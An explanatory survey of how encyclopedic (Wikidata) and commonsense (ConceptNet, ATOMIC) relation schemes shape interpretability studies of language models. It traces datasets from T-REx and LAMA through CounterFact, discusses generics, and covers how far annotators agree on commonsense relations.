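# Encyclopedic and commonsense relations as targets for interpreting what language models know

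## Relation triples and how they are used to study language models

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict missing or following words, and in doing so it picks up a good deal of information about the world. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, start with the example of a GPT model that reliably completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". Interpretability researchers try to work out what information like this a model holds, where the model stores it, and how the model retrieves it.

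To study what a language model knows, researchers need a list of things it might know, and they have mostly taken one from databases built for other purposes. The usual choice is Wikidata, the structured companion to Wikipedia, which records facts about named people, places and works. Fewer studies use ConceptNet or ATOMIC, which collect everyday knowledge, such as what a thing is for or what an event leads to.

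### Triples, knowledge graphs and relation schemes

These databases store knowledge as triples, which are statements of the form (subject, relation, object), such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). Together, triples form a knowledge graph, in which the subjects and objects are points and each relation is a labelled line between two of them. *T-REx* (Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from Wikidata in which the subject is Andorra (Q228), the relation is "official language" (P37) and the object is Catalan (Q7026). The identifiers tie the statement to particular database entries, whatever words a text uses for them.

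A relation scheme is the fixed list of relations that a database allows, with rules or examples for when each one holds. Wikidata's relations are largely encyclopedic, such as place of birth. Encyclopedic relations usually concern a named entity, and anyone can check their instances against a reference source. ConceptNet uses commonsense relations, such as UsedFor, which connect ordinary things or events and hold typically or plausibly.

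An early test of language models shows how much encyclopedic and commonsense relations can differ. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences, and used it to test several models, including BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, BERT-large ranked Rome and Florence equally at the top. The right answer is Florence, which a biography can confirm. For what a pond is for, it ranked swimming first, then fishing, bathing, and the expected answer, "fish". Swimming is plainly a correct answer too, but there is no comparable source to check it against. Before ranking, Petroni and colleagues remove any other objects that their data list for the same subject and relation, so whether "swimming" counts as an error depends on whether somebody entered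 it in the data.

Encyclopedic and commonsense relations overlap. For example, LAMA's Wikidata portion includes "English bulldog is a subclass of dog", which names no individual and which most people would call common knowledge.

### The parts of a transformer that matter

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector that the model holds for one token after one layer is a hidden state. For GPT-style models, Meng and colleagues write the step from one layer to the next as

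$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$. The layer keeps the previous hidden state and adds two contributions to it. The first, $a$, comes from attention, the operation that brings in information from earlier tokens. The second, $m$, comes from the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer), a small two-layer network that works on one token position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token into next-token probabilities, one for every token in its vocabulary.

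Attention is the only way information moves between token positions, so for a model to continue "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", information about Davis has to move from the tokens of his name to "the" at some layer. In a GPT-style model, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the model computes the hidden states of "Miles Davis" without access to "plays the". Unless an earlier part of the prompt indicates what the question will be, any information about trumpets in those states is there before the model has any sign that it will be needed.

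BERT fills in a blank using the words on both sides, so the blank can be anywhere in the sentence. However, *Knowledge-Aware Language Model Pretraining* (2020) notes that models that predict just the next token can be tested on LAMA only with sentences where the missing word comes last.

### From a triple to an experiment

*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) uses the triple (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet) as its running example. The researcher first writes a template for the relation, "[s] plays the", then replaces [s] with the subject to get the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". The relation is now expressed only by the wording of the prompt.

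The object then becomes the expected next token, but many objects are several tokens long. Petroni and colleagues left such objects out of LAMA, while Hernandez and colleagues kept them but scored only the first token.

Hernandez and colleagues then filter the triples, keeping only those for which the model's top prediction matches the object, since there is little point in searching a model for a fact it gets wrong. On average, about 238 of their 513 pairs of musician and instrument passed this filter in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, even though the prompt began with several other musicians and their instruments as examples.

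The researcher then looks for the internal state that carries the answer. This can mean that someone could compute "trumpet" from the hidden state alone, for instance from the state at "Davis" halfway through the layers. It can also mean that the model's output depends on that state, which calls for an intervention. Hernandez and colleagues shifted the state for Miles Davis toward the one for Cat Stevens, who plays the guitar, and GPT-J then wrote that Davis plays the guitar "live with his band". They ran such interventions because a state can contain information that the model doesn't use, so an intervention is better evidence for a claim about how the model works. Causal tracing, the best-known procedure of this kind, damages the input and then restores one hidden state at a time. Meng and colleagues used it to trace factual recall largely to MLPs in the middle layers, at the last token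 of the subject's name.

A result from one triple is weak evidence, so researchers repeat the procedure over many triples and average the results. Meng and colleagues averaged across 1,000 statements. Hernandez and colleagues report a score for each relation, which makes the relation the object of study.

### What the scheme settles in advance

The choice of scheme determines which questions researchers put to the model and which answers they count as correct, but it does not determine the results. Hernandez and colleagues found that GPT-J predicts the objects of some relations well even though their method could not recover those objects from the subject's hidden state. They could not have identified these relations from the list alone.

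Suppose a model completes "A pond is for" with "swimming" while the database lists only "fish". In a prompting test, this counts as an error. In an internal study, the filter described above removes the triple before researchers examine any hidden states, so the study covers only the model's knowledge that agrees with the database. The filter is a sensible precaution for birthplaces, but it may exclude much of what the model knows about the uses of ponds.

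Petroni and colleagues argue that their procedure gives a lower bound on what a model knows. They point out that a conventional database also fails if the user asks for "is-working-for" when the relation is named "works-for", so they see no reason to allow a model more latitude over wording. That argument is reasonable for wording, but the scores may not be a lower bound in other respects, since the same paper warns that BERT may get answers right merely because the subject and object often occur together in its training text.

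Conclusions drawn from a list of triples apply only to the kinds of knowledge the list covers. Meng and colleagues say that they did not investigate logical, spatial or numerical knowledge. In *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) make the related complaint that the field's studies concentrate on individual facts, and that how a model organizes and connects them remains poorly understood. A list of separate triples lends itself to studying facts one at a time.

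### How Wikidata's relations passed from dataset to dataset

Most of the encyclopedic relations in these experiments trace back to one dataset. Elsahar and colleagues built it by automatically matching Wikidata triples to the Wikipedia abstracts that express them, which produced 11 million matches. They intended it for tasks such as extracting facts from text and answering questions, not for studying the internals of language models.

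For LAMA, Petroni and colleagues took 41 relations from T-REx, with at most 1,000 triples each, and wrote one template per relation. They also took 16 relations from ConceptNet. Instead of writing templates for these, they searched Open Mind Common Sense, the collection of sentences on which ConceptNet was first built, for a sentence containing both the subject and the object of each triple, and blanked out the object. Each encyclopedic relation therefore had one fixed wording, while the wording of a commonsense relation could change from triple to triple. *BERTnesia* (2020) gives an example from each part: "The capital of Germany is" and "Rocks are", each with the last word missing. The relation is obvious in the first prompt, but the second could be completed with a colour, a texture or a weight.

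The answers also differ in kind. According to *Entities as Experts* (2020), most answers in the ConceptNet part are words like "fly", "cry" and "happy", which don't name entities. The study's models that focused on predicting entity mentions did better than BERT on the T-REx part but far worse on the ConceptNet part. This is an early sign that a method designed around named entities can by itself produce a gap between the two kinds of relation.

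The next dataset, ParaRel, dropped ConceptNet. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) built it in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* to test whether a model gives the same answer when a prompt is reworded, as with "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on". They started from LAMA's 41 Wikidata templates, discarded three relations as poorly defined or too mixed, and collected 328 phrasings for the other 38. They also restricted the model's choices to the objects that the database lists for the relation, so a question about a birthplace can only be answered with a listed place.

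Elazar and colleagues' consistency test works only for functional relations, which give each subject exactly one object. Under a one-to-many relation such as "shares a border with", a model can give two different answers that are both correct. Elazar and colleagues dropped three of the original 41 relations and count 31 of the rest as functional and seven as one-to-many, whereas Petroni and colleagues counted 25 and 16 among the full 41. Even if all three dropped relations were one-to-many, at least six others must have changed category between the two papers. Some of these changes may have come from filtering the triples, which Elazar and colleagues also did. The changes suggest that whether a relation has a single answer depends partly on how people prepare the data, even in Wikidata.

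CounterFact, the dataset that Meng and colleagues made for testing edits to a model's knowledge, takes its relations from ParaRel. Each of its 21,919 records derives from a ParaRel entry and pairs the true object with a false one from the same relation. A Wikidata query then finds neighbouring subjects, which share the true object. For the Eiffel Tower these might include the Louvre, which the model should still place in Paris after an edit changes the tower's location. This check requires a database that can list such subjects.

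Hernandez and colleagues report that they scraped six of their factual relations from Wikidata and took the rest from CounterFact, which was built from ParaRel. That account may be approximate, because the list includes the evolution of a Pokémon and the archnemesis of a superhero, which seem unlikely to have come from ParaRel. They curated the commonsense relations from scratch. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) later used both CounterFact and the dataset from Hernandez and colleagues to study Mamba, which is not a transformer.

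| Dataset | Encyclopedic relations | Commonsense relations |
|---|---|---|
| T-REx (2018) | 642, from Wikidata | none |
| LAMA (2019) | 41, from T-REx | 16, from ConceptNet |
| ParaRel (2021) | 38, from LAMA | none |
| CounterFact (2022) | about 34 (21,919 records at 645 per relation), from ParaRel | none |
| LRE dataset (2023) | 26, from CounterFact and Wikidata | 8, newly curated |

In this line of work, researchers used ConceptNet's relations when they studied models by prompting them, but the datasets they used to develop tracing and editing did not include those relations. Commonsense relations returned in 2023, but there were few of them and each had few examples, for a total of 374 compared with 9,696 factual examples.

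### The two questions

This history leaves open whether models process commonsense relations differently from encyclopedic ones. A model might get "swimming" from its hidden state for "pond" in much the same way as it gets "trumpet" from its hidden state for "Miles Davis", or it might compute the two answers in quite different ways.

If there is a difference, it could come from the knowledge itself. Perhaps what a model has learned about ponds is a spread of loose associations, with no single fact to locate. The difference could also come from the scheme, if UsedFor groups things that a model distinguishes or if the database omits good answers. Or it could come from the method, since scoring one expected token is harmless for birthplaces but much less so for uses. LAMA's results cannot separate these explanations, because its ConceptNet and Wikidata parts differ in content, in relations and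 in how Petroni and colleagues made the prompts.

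## How Wikidata, ConceptNet and ATOMIC define their relations

Differences in how Wikidata, ConceptNet and ATOMIC define their relations and collect their entries may explain some of the gap between encyclopedic and commonsense results. Wikidata's editors write rules for each relation and publish lists of entries that break them. ConceptNet's maintainers give each relation a short definition and an example or two. For ATOMIC, a collection of everyday inferences about people and events, crowdworkers wrote answers in their own words.

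### Place of birth in Wikidata

Wikidata calls its relations properties and numbers each one, so place of birth is P19. CityGraph's *place of birth (P19)*, a page on a New York University Abu Dhabi site that appears to copy Wikidata's entry, defines it as the "most specific known" birth location of a person, animal or fictional character, such as a city rather than a country, or a hospital rather than a city. Someone born in a hospital in Florence was also born in Florence, in Tuscany and in Italy. All four answers are true, but the instruction to choose the most specific known location leaves a single correct value. That value can change from Florence to the hospital if an editor later finds out which hospital it was.

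Editors attach further rules, called constraints, to properties. *Formalizing and validating Wikidata’s property constraints using SHACL and SPARQL* counts 32 types of constraint and estimates that 99% of properties have at least one. A subject-type constraint limits what kind of thing the subject can be. The subject of date of birth, for example, has to be a human, a fictional character or another kind of living being. A value-type constraint limits the object in the same way, so a place of birth has to be a place.

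The single-value constraint is the closest Wikidata comes to declaring a relation functional. According to Wikidata's *Help:Property constraints portal/Single value*, it means that a property "generally only has a single value". Place of birth is one of the examples, so it is functional by convention. If sources disagree about where somebody was born, editors can keep all the places, rank the most trustworthy one as preferred, and mark any they believe to be wrong as deprecated. Editors can also list exceptions to a constraint. For example, the constraint on capitals has an exception for the Canary Islands, which have two capitals.

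A bare triple has no room for dates or sources, so Wikidata lets editors add them to each statement. Qualifiers are extra fields that record when or how a statement holds. For example, Lionel Messi has two citizenships, Spanish and Argentine, each with its own start date. Wikidata also lists two capitals for the United States, which do not break the single-value rule because their start dates differ. References give a statement's source, such as the web page cited for Messi's height. A dataset built from Wikidata can easily lose much of this information. For example, the simplest query for the capital of the United States returns only the current one, because editors have ranked it as preferred.

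Wikidata lets people save entries that violate its constraints. Its software lists the violations in public reports, and editors decide what to do about them. Editors once expected every item with a place of birth to have a sex or gender too, but they have since downgraded that rule to a suggestion for people entering data. Rules can also be unclear because their official definitions are in ordinary language. The constraints paper defines them formally and compares the results with Wikidata's reports. The reports flagged 5,073 items for having more than one male population, but the paper rejects 4,841 of these because an editor had already marked one figure as preferred.

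Wikidata is by far the largest of the three schemes. It has 120,801,907 items in 2026, according to Wikipedia. About a third of its items describe scholarly articles, according to The Signpost (2026), the newspaper of Wikipedia's editors, and those items are now in a separate graph. More than 9,900 properties had constraints in February 2023.

### ConceptNet's sentences, relations and weights

ConceptNet began as a by-product of Open Mind Common Sense, an MIT Media Lab project that collected sentences of everyday knowledge from volunteers on the web. In *ConceptNet*, Liu and Singh (2004) describe software that turned 700,000 of these sentences, from over 14,000 people, into 1.6 million assertions. *An open, multilingual knowledge graph*, a paper on ConceptNet, lists later additions, including dictionary-style knowledge from WordNet, a set of high-level categories from OpenCyc, and word associations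 from online games.

The wording of the sentences helped to determine the relation. *Commonsense Reasoning and Large Network Analysis* (Diochnos, 2013) examines version 4 of the database in detail. That version stores most of its assertions with a sentence template, such as "Something you find [B] is [A]" for AtLocation. Some sentences fit more than one template. ConceptNet 4 correctly lists "bread knives are for cutting bread" under UsedFor, but stores it with the template "[A] are [B]", which belongs to IsA and would make a bread knife a kind of bread-cutting. Among 566,094 English assertions, Diochnos found only 833 in which the relation and its template disagreed. Other entries make no sense. One of the first puts "something" at the location "to", which came from the fragment "Somewhere something can be is next to".

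Version 4 also recorded a frequency for each assertion, a number for how far the relation holds. A plain statement had a frequency of 5, and a negated one had −5. The disagreements were more common here, at 2,480. For example, the database correctly places milk in the refrigerator with a frequency of 5, but the template attached to that assertion has −5.

ConceptNet's *Relations* defines the 34 relations of ConceptNet 5, the current series, and gives examples. It defines UsedFor as "A is used for B; the purpose of A is B", as in a bridge and crossing water, and Causes as "A and B are events, and it is typical for A to cause B", as in exercise and sweat. Some definitions are strict, such as that of IsA, which includes the phrase "every A is a B". Others use the word "typically", and a few cover two cases. AtLocation means either a typical location, as with butter in the refrigerator, or an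 inherent one, as with Boston in Massachusetts.

ConceptNet 5.5, from 2017, has over 21 million edges (its term for triples) across many languages. Most of ConceptNet's edges are not what people usually mean by common sense. Shen and Kejriwal (2020), in *A Data-Driven Study of Commonsense Knowledge using the ConceptNet Knowledge Base*, drew four million triples at random from version 5.7. RelatedTo, Synonym and FormOf (which links "slept" to "sleep") made up about four-fifths of the sample. UsedFor had 13,212 triples and Causes had 3,705, together less than half a percent.

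Each ConceptNet edge now has a weight instead of the old frequency. On ConceptNet's website, the claim that Jesus Christ judges people's souls after they die has a weight of 1.0, and one volunteer is its only listed source. The same volunteer's claim that reading to your children causes them to learn to love books also has a weight of 1.0. An edge about what a memo pad is for has five listed contributors and a weight of 4.47. The weight therefore seems to reflect how much support an entry has from contributors and other sources. It does not estimate how often the relation holds, so something that happens only occasionally could have a high weight if many people mentioned it.

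### ATOMIC's if-then relations

ATOMIC starts from events instead of things. For *ATOMIC*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) took about 24,000 short event phrases from stories, books and other text, and replaced the people in them with placeholders such as PersonX and PersonY. A typical event is "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment". Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then wrote what they would expect to come before, after or along with each event.

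ATOMIC has nine relations. Six concern PersonX, the person who acts: xIntent is why they acted, xNeed is what they had to do first, xAttr is what sort of person they seem to be, xReact is how they feel afterwards, xWant is what they would then want to do, and xEffect is what happens to them. The other three, oReact, oWant and oEffect, cover the feelings, wants and outcomes of anyone else involved. An event can have several answers for the same relation. For example, a compliment might lead PersonY to return it or to blush, and ATOMIC can include both.

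This produced about 877,000 triples, or roughly 36 per event and four for each combination of event and relation. ATOMIC routinely collects several answers for the same event and relation, whereas a Wikidata editor who finds two birthplaces for one person has a conflict to resolve. The answers are free text, so two workers with the same idea can easily produce two different objects.

*(Comet-)Atomic 2020* (Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2021) expanded the collection to 1.33 million triples and 23 relations. It kept the nine original relations as a social-interaction group and added seven physical-entity relations, such as ObjectUse and MadeUpOf, and seven event-centered relations, such as Causes, IsBefore and HinderedBy. Many of the additions adapt relations from ConceptNet. The new HinderedBy relation records what could hinder an event. For example, someone who wants to adopt a cat may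 find out that they are allergic.

ObjectUse is the counterpart of UsedFor, but Hwang and colleagues allow unusual uses as well as typical ones. For example, a popcorn bucket normally holds popcorn but could store other things if necessary. A model that gives an odd but workable use for an object could be right under ObjectUse and wrong under a strict reading of UsedFor as "the purpose of A is B". Two datasets that both appear to test what things are for may therefore score the same answer differently.

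### Three relations under the same tests

The table compares place of birth with ConceptNet's versions of UsedFor and Causes.

| Test | Place of birth (P19) | UsedFor | Causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does each subject have one object? | Yes by convention, with exceptions | No | No |
| Are the types fixed? | Yes: a person, animal or fictional character, and a place | No | In the definition, events on both sides |
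| Does it hold always or typically? | It is a settled fact about one individual | The definition doesn't say | Typically |
| Does context change it? | Only the name or borders of the place | Yes | Yes |
| What would refute an instance? | Good evidence of a different birthplace | No agreed test | No single counterexample |

A subject can have several UsedFor objects because it has several uses or because people word the same use differently. A bridge can be used for crossing water, crossing a railway, or fishing, which are different uses. But "cross water" and "get over a river" are close to the same use, and ConceptNet would store them as separate nodes because its nodes are phrases. Shen and Kejriwal report 0.833 distinct entities per triple in ConceptNet, compared with 0.055 in Freebase, an older database of encyclopedic facts. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the Freebase figure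 comes from FB15k, a benchmark subset chosen for entities that occur often. Still, a ratio of 0.833 means that many phrases in ConceptNet appear only once or twice. A researcher can't tell from the number of objects alone whether people disagree about the answer or have worded it differently.

The types of things a relation can connect are loosely defined too. UsedFor applies to objects such as bridges, but ConceptNet also uses it for activities, such as waging war to show power. This is a normal way to speak, but it means the relation covers both what people do with objects and why they do things. ConceptNet has a separate relation, MotivatedByGoal, for the second of these. Subjects can also be ambiguous. In *Predicting ConceptNet Path Quality Using Crowdsourced Assessments of Naturalness*, Zhou, Schockaert and Shah (2019) note that ConceptNet separates the senses of a word only coarsely,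 by part of speech. In their example, a path from "lead" to "poison" goes through the verb, when the sensible connection is the metal.

Context can change which name is used for a place of birth, but not the place itself. Immanuel Kant was born in Königsberg, which is now Kaliningrad, and a model could reasonably give either name. With exercise and sweat, context can change the outcome, since few people sweat on a short walk on a cold day. Such a walk wouldn't count as a refutation of the triple, and it is not obvious what would. By contrast, researchers know what kind of evidence would settle a question about someone's birthplace.

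These tests only partly match the division between encyclopedic and commonsense relations. Country of citizenship is encyclopedic but can have several objects, as Messi's case shows, while the number of legs on a spider is common knowledge and has one answer. Comparing place of birth with UsedFor therefore changes at least two things at once: whether the knowledge is about a named individual and whether it has a single answer. The number of answers matters by itself for causal tracing, which scores a single expected object.

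### Why "typically" has no simple truth condition

"Exercise causes sweat" is a generic statement, a general claim that tolerates exceptions. Philosophers and linguists have spent decades trying to say exactly when such statements are true. *Generic Generalizations* (Leslie and Lerner, 2016), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reviews the main attempts.

"Birds fly" can't mean that all birds fly, because penguins don't. Nor can it mean that most do, if other generics work the same way. People accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" although fewer than one mosquito in a hundred carries it. They reject "books are paperbacks" although most books are. Perhaps the right cutoff is simply some other number. Suppose a generic about a kind $K$ and a property $F$ is true when

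$$\frac{|K \cap F|}{|K|} > \theta$$

for some threshold $\theta$. Only some female ducks lay eggs, so the share of ducks that lay eggs is smaller than the share that are female. Any threshold low enough to make "ducks lay eggs" true will therefore make "ducks are female" true as well. People accept the first sentence and reject the second, so no single threshold can match their judgments.

There are more sophisticated proposals. The linguist Ariel Cohen counts only the members of the kind that have one of a relevant set of alternatives. For egg-laying, the alternatives are the different ways of reproducing, so males aren't counted and "Ducks lay eggs" comes out true. Leslie (2008), in *Generics*, argues that generics express a basic way of generalizing that doesn't involve counting. She holds that people readily generalize certain kinds of property to a whole species, such as how it reproduces.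 They also generalize dangerous properties from very few cases, which would explain the mosquito example.

Both proposals make the truth of a generic depend on information that a ConceptNet triple has no field for. Cohen's requires a set of alternatives, and Leslie's requires some idea of what kind of property is involved and how much it matters to people. Replacing "typically" with an exact percentage, such as the share of exercise sessions that end in sweat, would therefore not settle whether the generic is true.

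ConceptNet's definition of Causes contains the word "typical", but many of the volunteers' sentences were bare generics, which have no such word. Adding it can change whether a sentence is true. "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" is true, but "mosquitoes typically carry the West Nile virus" is false. An entry can therefore be correct as the volunteer wrote it but incorrect under the definition of the relation it was assigned to.

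### Popcorn and watching a movie

Zhou and colleagues describe the knowledge in ConceptNet as "informal, subjective and vague" by design, and say that many commonsense assertions hold only in some circumstances and to some extent. Their example is an entry that makes popcorn a requirement for watching a movie. The entry is false, since anyone can watch a movie without popcorn, but people do associate the two, and a system without that association would lack some common knowledge.

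The relation is presumably HasPrerequisite, which ConceptNet defines as "In order for A to happen, B needs to happen". This definition doesn't include "typically", so the entry can't be defended as a generalization. The object is also of the wrong type, because popcorn isn't something that happens. A volunteer asked what you need for a movie may well have answered with what you need for a good evening, and "popcorn" is a sensible answer to that.

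The entry accurately records what people associate with movies, but it is wrong about what watching a movie requires. A model that has learned the association might complete "To watch a movie, you need" with "popcorn", which would count as correct against the database. A high score on such entries could therefore mean that a model shares people's associations, and is weaker evidence that it understands what a prerequisite is.

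Zhou and colleagues asked people which of two chains of ConceptNet relations seemed more natural, without defining "natural". They did not try to decide which individual statements are true. Their method is a reasonable way to filter out nonsense, but it doesn't help with the popcorn entry, because a false statement can seem entirely natural. Whether people agree when asked directly about truth or plausibility is a separate question.

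### Overlapping and negated relations

Even if individual entries are loose, the relations might still be distinct from one another. Shen and Kejriwal tested this with graph embeddings, which give each phrase in the sample a vector learned from the graph's pattern of connections. They represented the step from subject to object in each triple as the difference $\vec{t} - \vec{h}$, where $\vec{h}$ is the subject's vector and $\vec{t}$ is the object's. They then averaged these differences over all the triples of each relation and compared relations by the angle between their average vectors.

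Relations that one would expect to be close often were. HasSubevent resembled its special cases, HasFirstSubevent and HasLastSubevent, and Causes resembled CausesDesire. A simpler measure, the share of subjects two relations have in common, also linked UsedFor with AtLocation and Causes with HasSubevent.

More surprisingly, the embedding placed Desires close to NotDesires, and UsedFor close to NotUsedFor. NotDesires and NotUsedFor are among the few ConceptNet relations for things that don't hold, and in logic a set and its complement have nothing in common. Shen and Kejriwal looked at Desires in more detail, with 8,352 triples after they removed duplicates and 16 pairs of phrases that appeared under both relations. When they plotted the triples in two dimensions, the positive and negative ones overlapped almost completely.

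The vectors do contain some trace of negation, but it takes training to find it. A classifier trained on labelled triples could tell Desires from NotDesires 76% of the time. Guessing would give about 51%, because the two groups are nearly equal in size.

The difference $\vec{t} - \vec{h}$ is computed from the two phrases alone, and as Shen and Kejriwal point out, the same kinds of phrases appear under both relations. A person may want to see one movie and not another. Two encyclopedic relations could overlap in the same way. Place of birth and place of death both connect people to towns, so their average vectors might also be close. The study did not compare commonsense relations with a matched set of encyclopedic ones, so it can't show that the overlap is specific to common sense.

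The embedding itself may also be unreliable. The software learns a separate vector for each relation, which should point in roughly the same direction as the average of the differences. The two were negatively correlated for 25 of the 49 relations, but Shen and Kejriwal took the absolute value and so counted these as agreement. The correlations for UsedFor, Causes, Desires and NotDesires were all positive and above 0.9, so the findings about these four are more reliable than the comparison as a whole.

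The study does support the narrower claim that the kinds of phrases a relation connects are a poor guide to what the relation means. A method that detects only those kinds could therefore confuse what people want with what they don't want. The same would be true of any similar method used on the hidden states of a language model.

### Common sense in Wikidata and encyclopedic facts in ConceptNet

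Both databases mix encyclopedic and commonsense knowledge. ConceptNet's examples for IsA include "Chicago is a city" as well as "a car is a vehicle". Its maintainers also tried to import facts from DBpedia, which extracts structured data from Wikipedia, and although they abandoned the attempt, remnants are still in the data. Shen and Kejriwal's sample has ten such relations, including capital, occupation and genre, with about 2,000 triples out of four million. A researcher who draws triples from ConceptNet without looking at them can end up with a few facts about capitals and a very large number of synonyms.

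*Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge* (Ilievski, Oltramari and colleagues, 2021) sorts the relations of many commonsense collections into 13 dimensions, including utility, part-whole, spatial, temporal, and desire or goal, so that sources can be compared even when they name their relations differently. UsedFor, for example, belongs to utility whichever database it comes from. When the researchers added knowledge from each dimension to systems that answer commonsense questions, the temporal and desire or goal dimensions helped most, while lexical knowledge and distinctness (red is not blue) helped little. The dimensions that ConceptNet covers most heavily are therefore not necessarily the useful ones, and "performance on ConceptNet" is hard to interpret without knowing which relations a test includes.

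Wikidata has properties called "has use", "has cause" and "has effect". In *Commonsense Knowledge in Wikidata*, Ilievski, Szekely and Schwabe (2020) examined how much common sense Wikidata contains. They looked for statements about well-known general concepts rather than named individuals, kept relations that apply across many subjects, and mapped the result onto 15 ConceptNet relations. This subset was a small part of Wikidata and had been growing slightly more slowly than the rest. It also overlapped little with existing commonsense collections, so Wikidata's editors and ConceptNet's volunteers seem to have written down different things.

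Wikidata editors can add the same qualifiers, ranks and references to a statement about what a hammer is used for as to a statement about where somebody was born. Generics remain difficult, though, because a reference may show only that somebody else has made the same generalization. The "has cause" property also covers more than one kind of relation, since it can describe the cause of a particular shipwreck, which an inquiry would investigate, or the causes of shipwrecks in general, which is another generic claim.

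Still, comparing relations within Wikidata is cleaner than the usual comparison between Wikidata and ConceptNet. A researcher could test a model on "place of birth" and "has use" with entries that share a database, an editorial system and a kind of identifier. If the performance gap between the two relations largely disappeared, the cause would probably be how ConceptNet collected and stored its entries. If the gap remained, that explanation would look weaker, although the researcher would still have to match the relations for how many correct answers they allow and how often their subjects appear in text.

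## How far people agree about commonsense relations

People can disagree about which relation a sentence expresses, or about whether the sentence is true. Two sentences that Becker, Korfhage and Frank (2019) annotated in *Implicit Knowledge in Argumentative Texts* illustrate the difference. One says that dog dirt is "a hygiene problem", which they label IsA. Someone could reasonably choose HasProperty instead without doubting the sentence. The other says that fees make students take longer to finish their studies. Most people would label that Causes, including people who think it is false. The meaning of a low agreement score therefore depends on whether annotators were choosing a relation or judging truth.

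### Correcting agreement for chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. This is hard to interpret by itself, because two people who label statements true or false by tossing coins will agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if both annotators kept their overall mix of labels but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

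Suppose two annotators judge 100 statements. Both call 40 of them true and another 40 false. They disagree on the other 20, and each annotator calls ten of those true. They agree on 80% of the statements. Each annotator calls half the statements true, so $p_e = 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, and $\kappa = (0.8 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.6$.

If most of the statements are sensible, both annotators might call 75 true and only five false, and again split on 20. They still agree on 80%, but each now says "true" 85% of the time, so chance alone would produce 74.5% agreement, and kappa falls to 0.22. Having more labels to choose from raises kappa for the same rate of agreement, because random choices then match less often.

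| Task | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false, half the statements true | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| True or false, 85% of the statements true | 80% | 74.5% | 0.22 |
| Ten relations, all equally common | 80% | 10% | 0.78 |

Kappas from different tasks are therefore not directly comparable. Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to more than two annotators. It measures observed agreement as the share of annotator pairs who agree on each item, averaged over items, and estimates chance agreement from all annotators' pooled labels.

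### Which relation applies

Becker and colleagues studied 112 short argumentative texts. Annotators first wrote down the unstated knowledge that connects the steps of each argument, adding 1,295 sentences in the final version. Two annotators then labelled the original texts and the added sentences. For each triple, they marked two concepts and chose one of 37 ConceptNet relations, or NONE if no relation fitted.

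The annotators mostly agreed about the concepts, with a word overlap of 77%, but much less about the relations, with a kappa of 0.45. Becker and colleagues don't give the raw agreement, but the frequencies of the most common relations suggest that the annotators would agree about 10% of the time by chance. If so, they chose the same relation roughly half the time.

Overlap between ConceptNet's relations seems a more likely main cause of the disagreement than gaps in its list. In preliminary trials, Becker and colleagues noticed that several relations often suited the same sentence, so they let annotators assign more than one. An expert, who was also one of the paper's authors, then settled the final labels. In the final version, only 33 of 1,871 text segments and added sentences needed the label NONE, which suggests that the list had few gaps.

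Annotators of the same corpus also sorted clauses into types such as events, states and generic sentences. Their kappa was only 0.34, which suggests that generic statements are hard to recognize. The imbalance in the second row of the table probably explains some of the low agreement, since 84% of the added sentences ended up as generic.

These results come from two people labelling arguments, which is harder than checking ready-made triples. They still matter to anyone looking for ConceptNet's relations inside a model. If a method fails to separate IsA from HasProperty in the hidden states, the method may be weak, the model may lack the distinction, or people may not apply it consistently themselves.

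### Which path seems more natural

Zhou and colleagues asked people to compare ConceptNet chains for naturalness, which didn't require them to choose a relation or judge whether a statement was true. The researchers preferred comparisons to scores because people have different thresholds for calling something natural, and a person's threshold can drift as they see more bad examples.

Zhou and colleagues collected answers from 16 people on each of 59 pairs of chains. On 16 of these pairs, at least 13 people made the same choice. On 24 pairs, the split was 10 to 6 or closer, including seven ties. Always predicting the majority choice would match 70.1% of the individual answers, and they describe the agreement as high.

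Their table of splits can also be read as showing weaker agreement than the 70.1% suggests. If everyone had tossed a coin, the larger side of each group of 16 would still average about 60%, so the 70.1% should be compared with 60%, not 50%. Two randomly chosen people agreed about a pair only 59.5% of the time, which gives a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.19 if chance agreement is 50%.

Agreement varied a lot between pairs, though, which the average doesn't show. People clearly agreed about some pairs and almost not at all about others. If they had answered by tossing a coin, about one of the 59 pairs would have split 13 to 3 or wider, but 16 did.

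Careless work can't explain much of this, because Zhou and colleagues kept only questionnaires with correct answers to all 13 control questions. The forced choice probably explains more, because someone who finds two chains equally natural still has to pick one. A tie can therefore arise even when nobody disagrees.

### Whether a statement is acceptable

The ATOMIC papers come closer to testing whether inferences are true. Sap and colleagues showed workers individual inferences that other workers had written, and these raters judged 86.2% of them valid. The figure was highest for how PersonX feels after an event, at 95%, and lowest for what sort of person PersonX seems to be, at 78%. This pattern is plausible. ATOMIC describes someone who makes another person's coffee as both "helpful" and "deferential", and "deferential" requires reading much more into the event.

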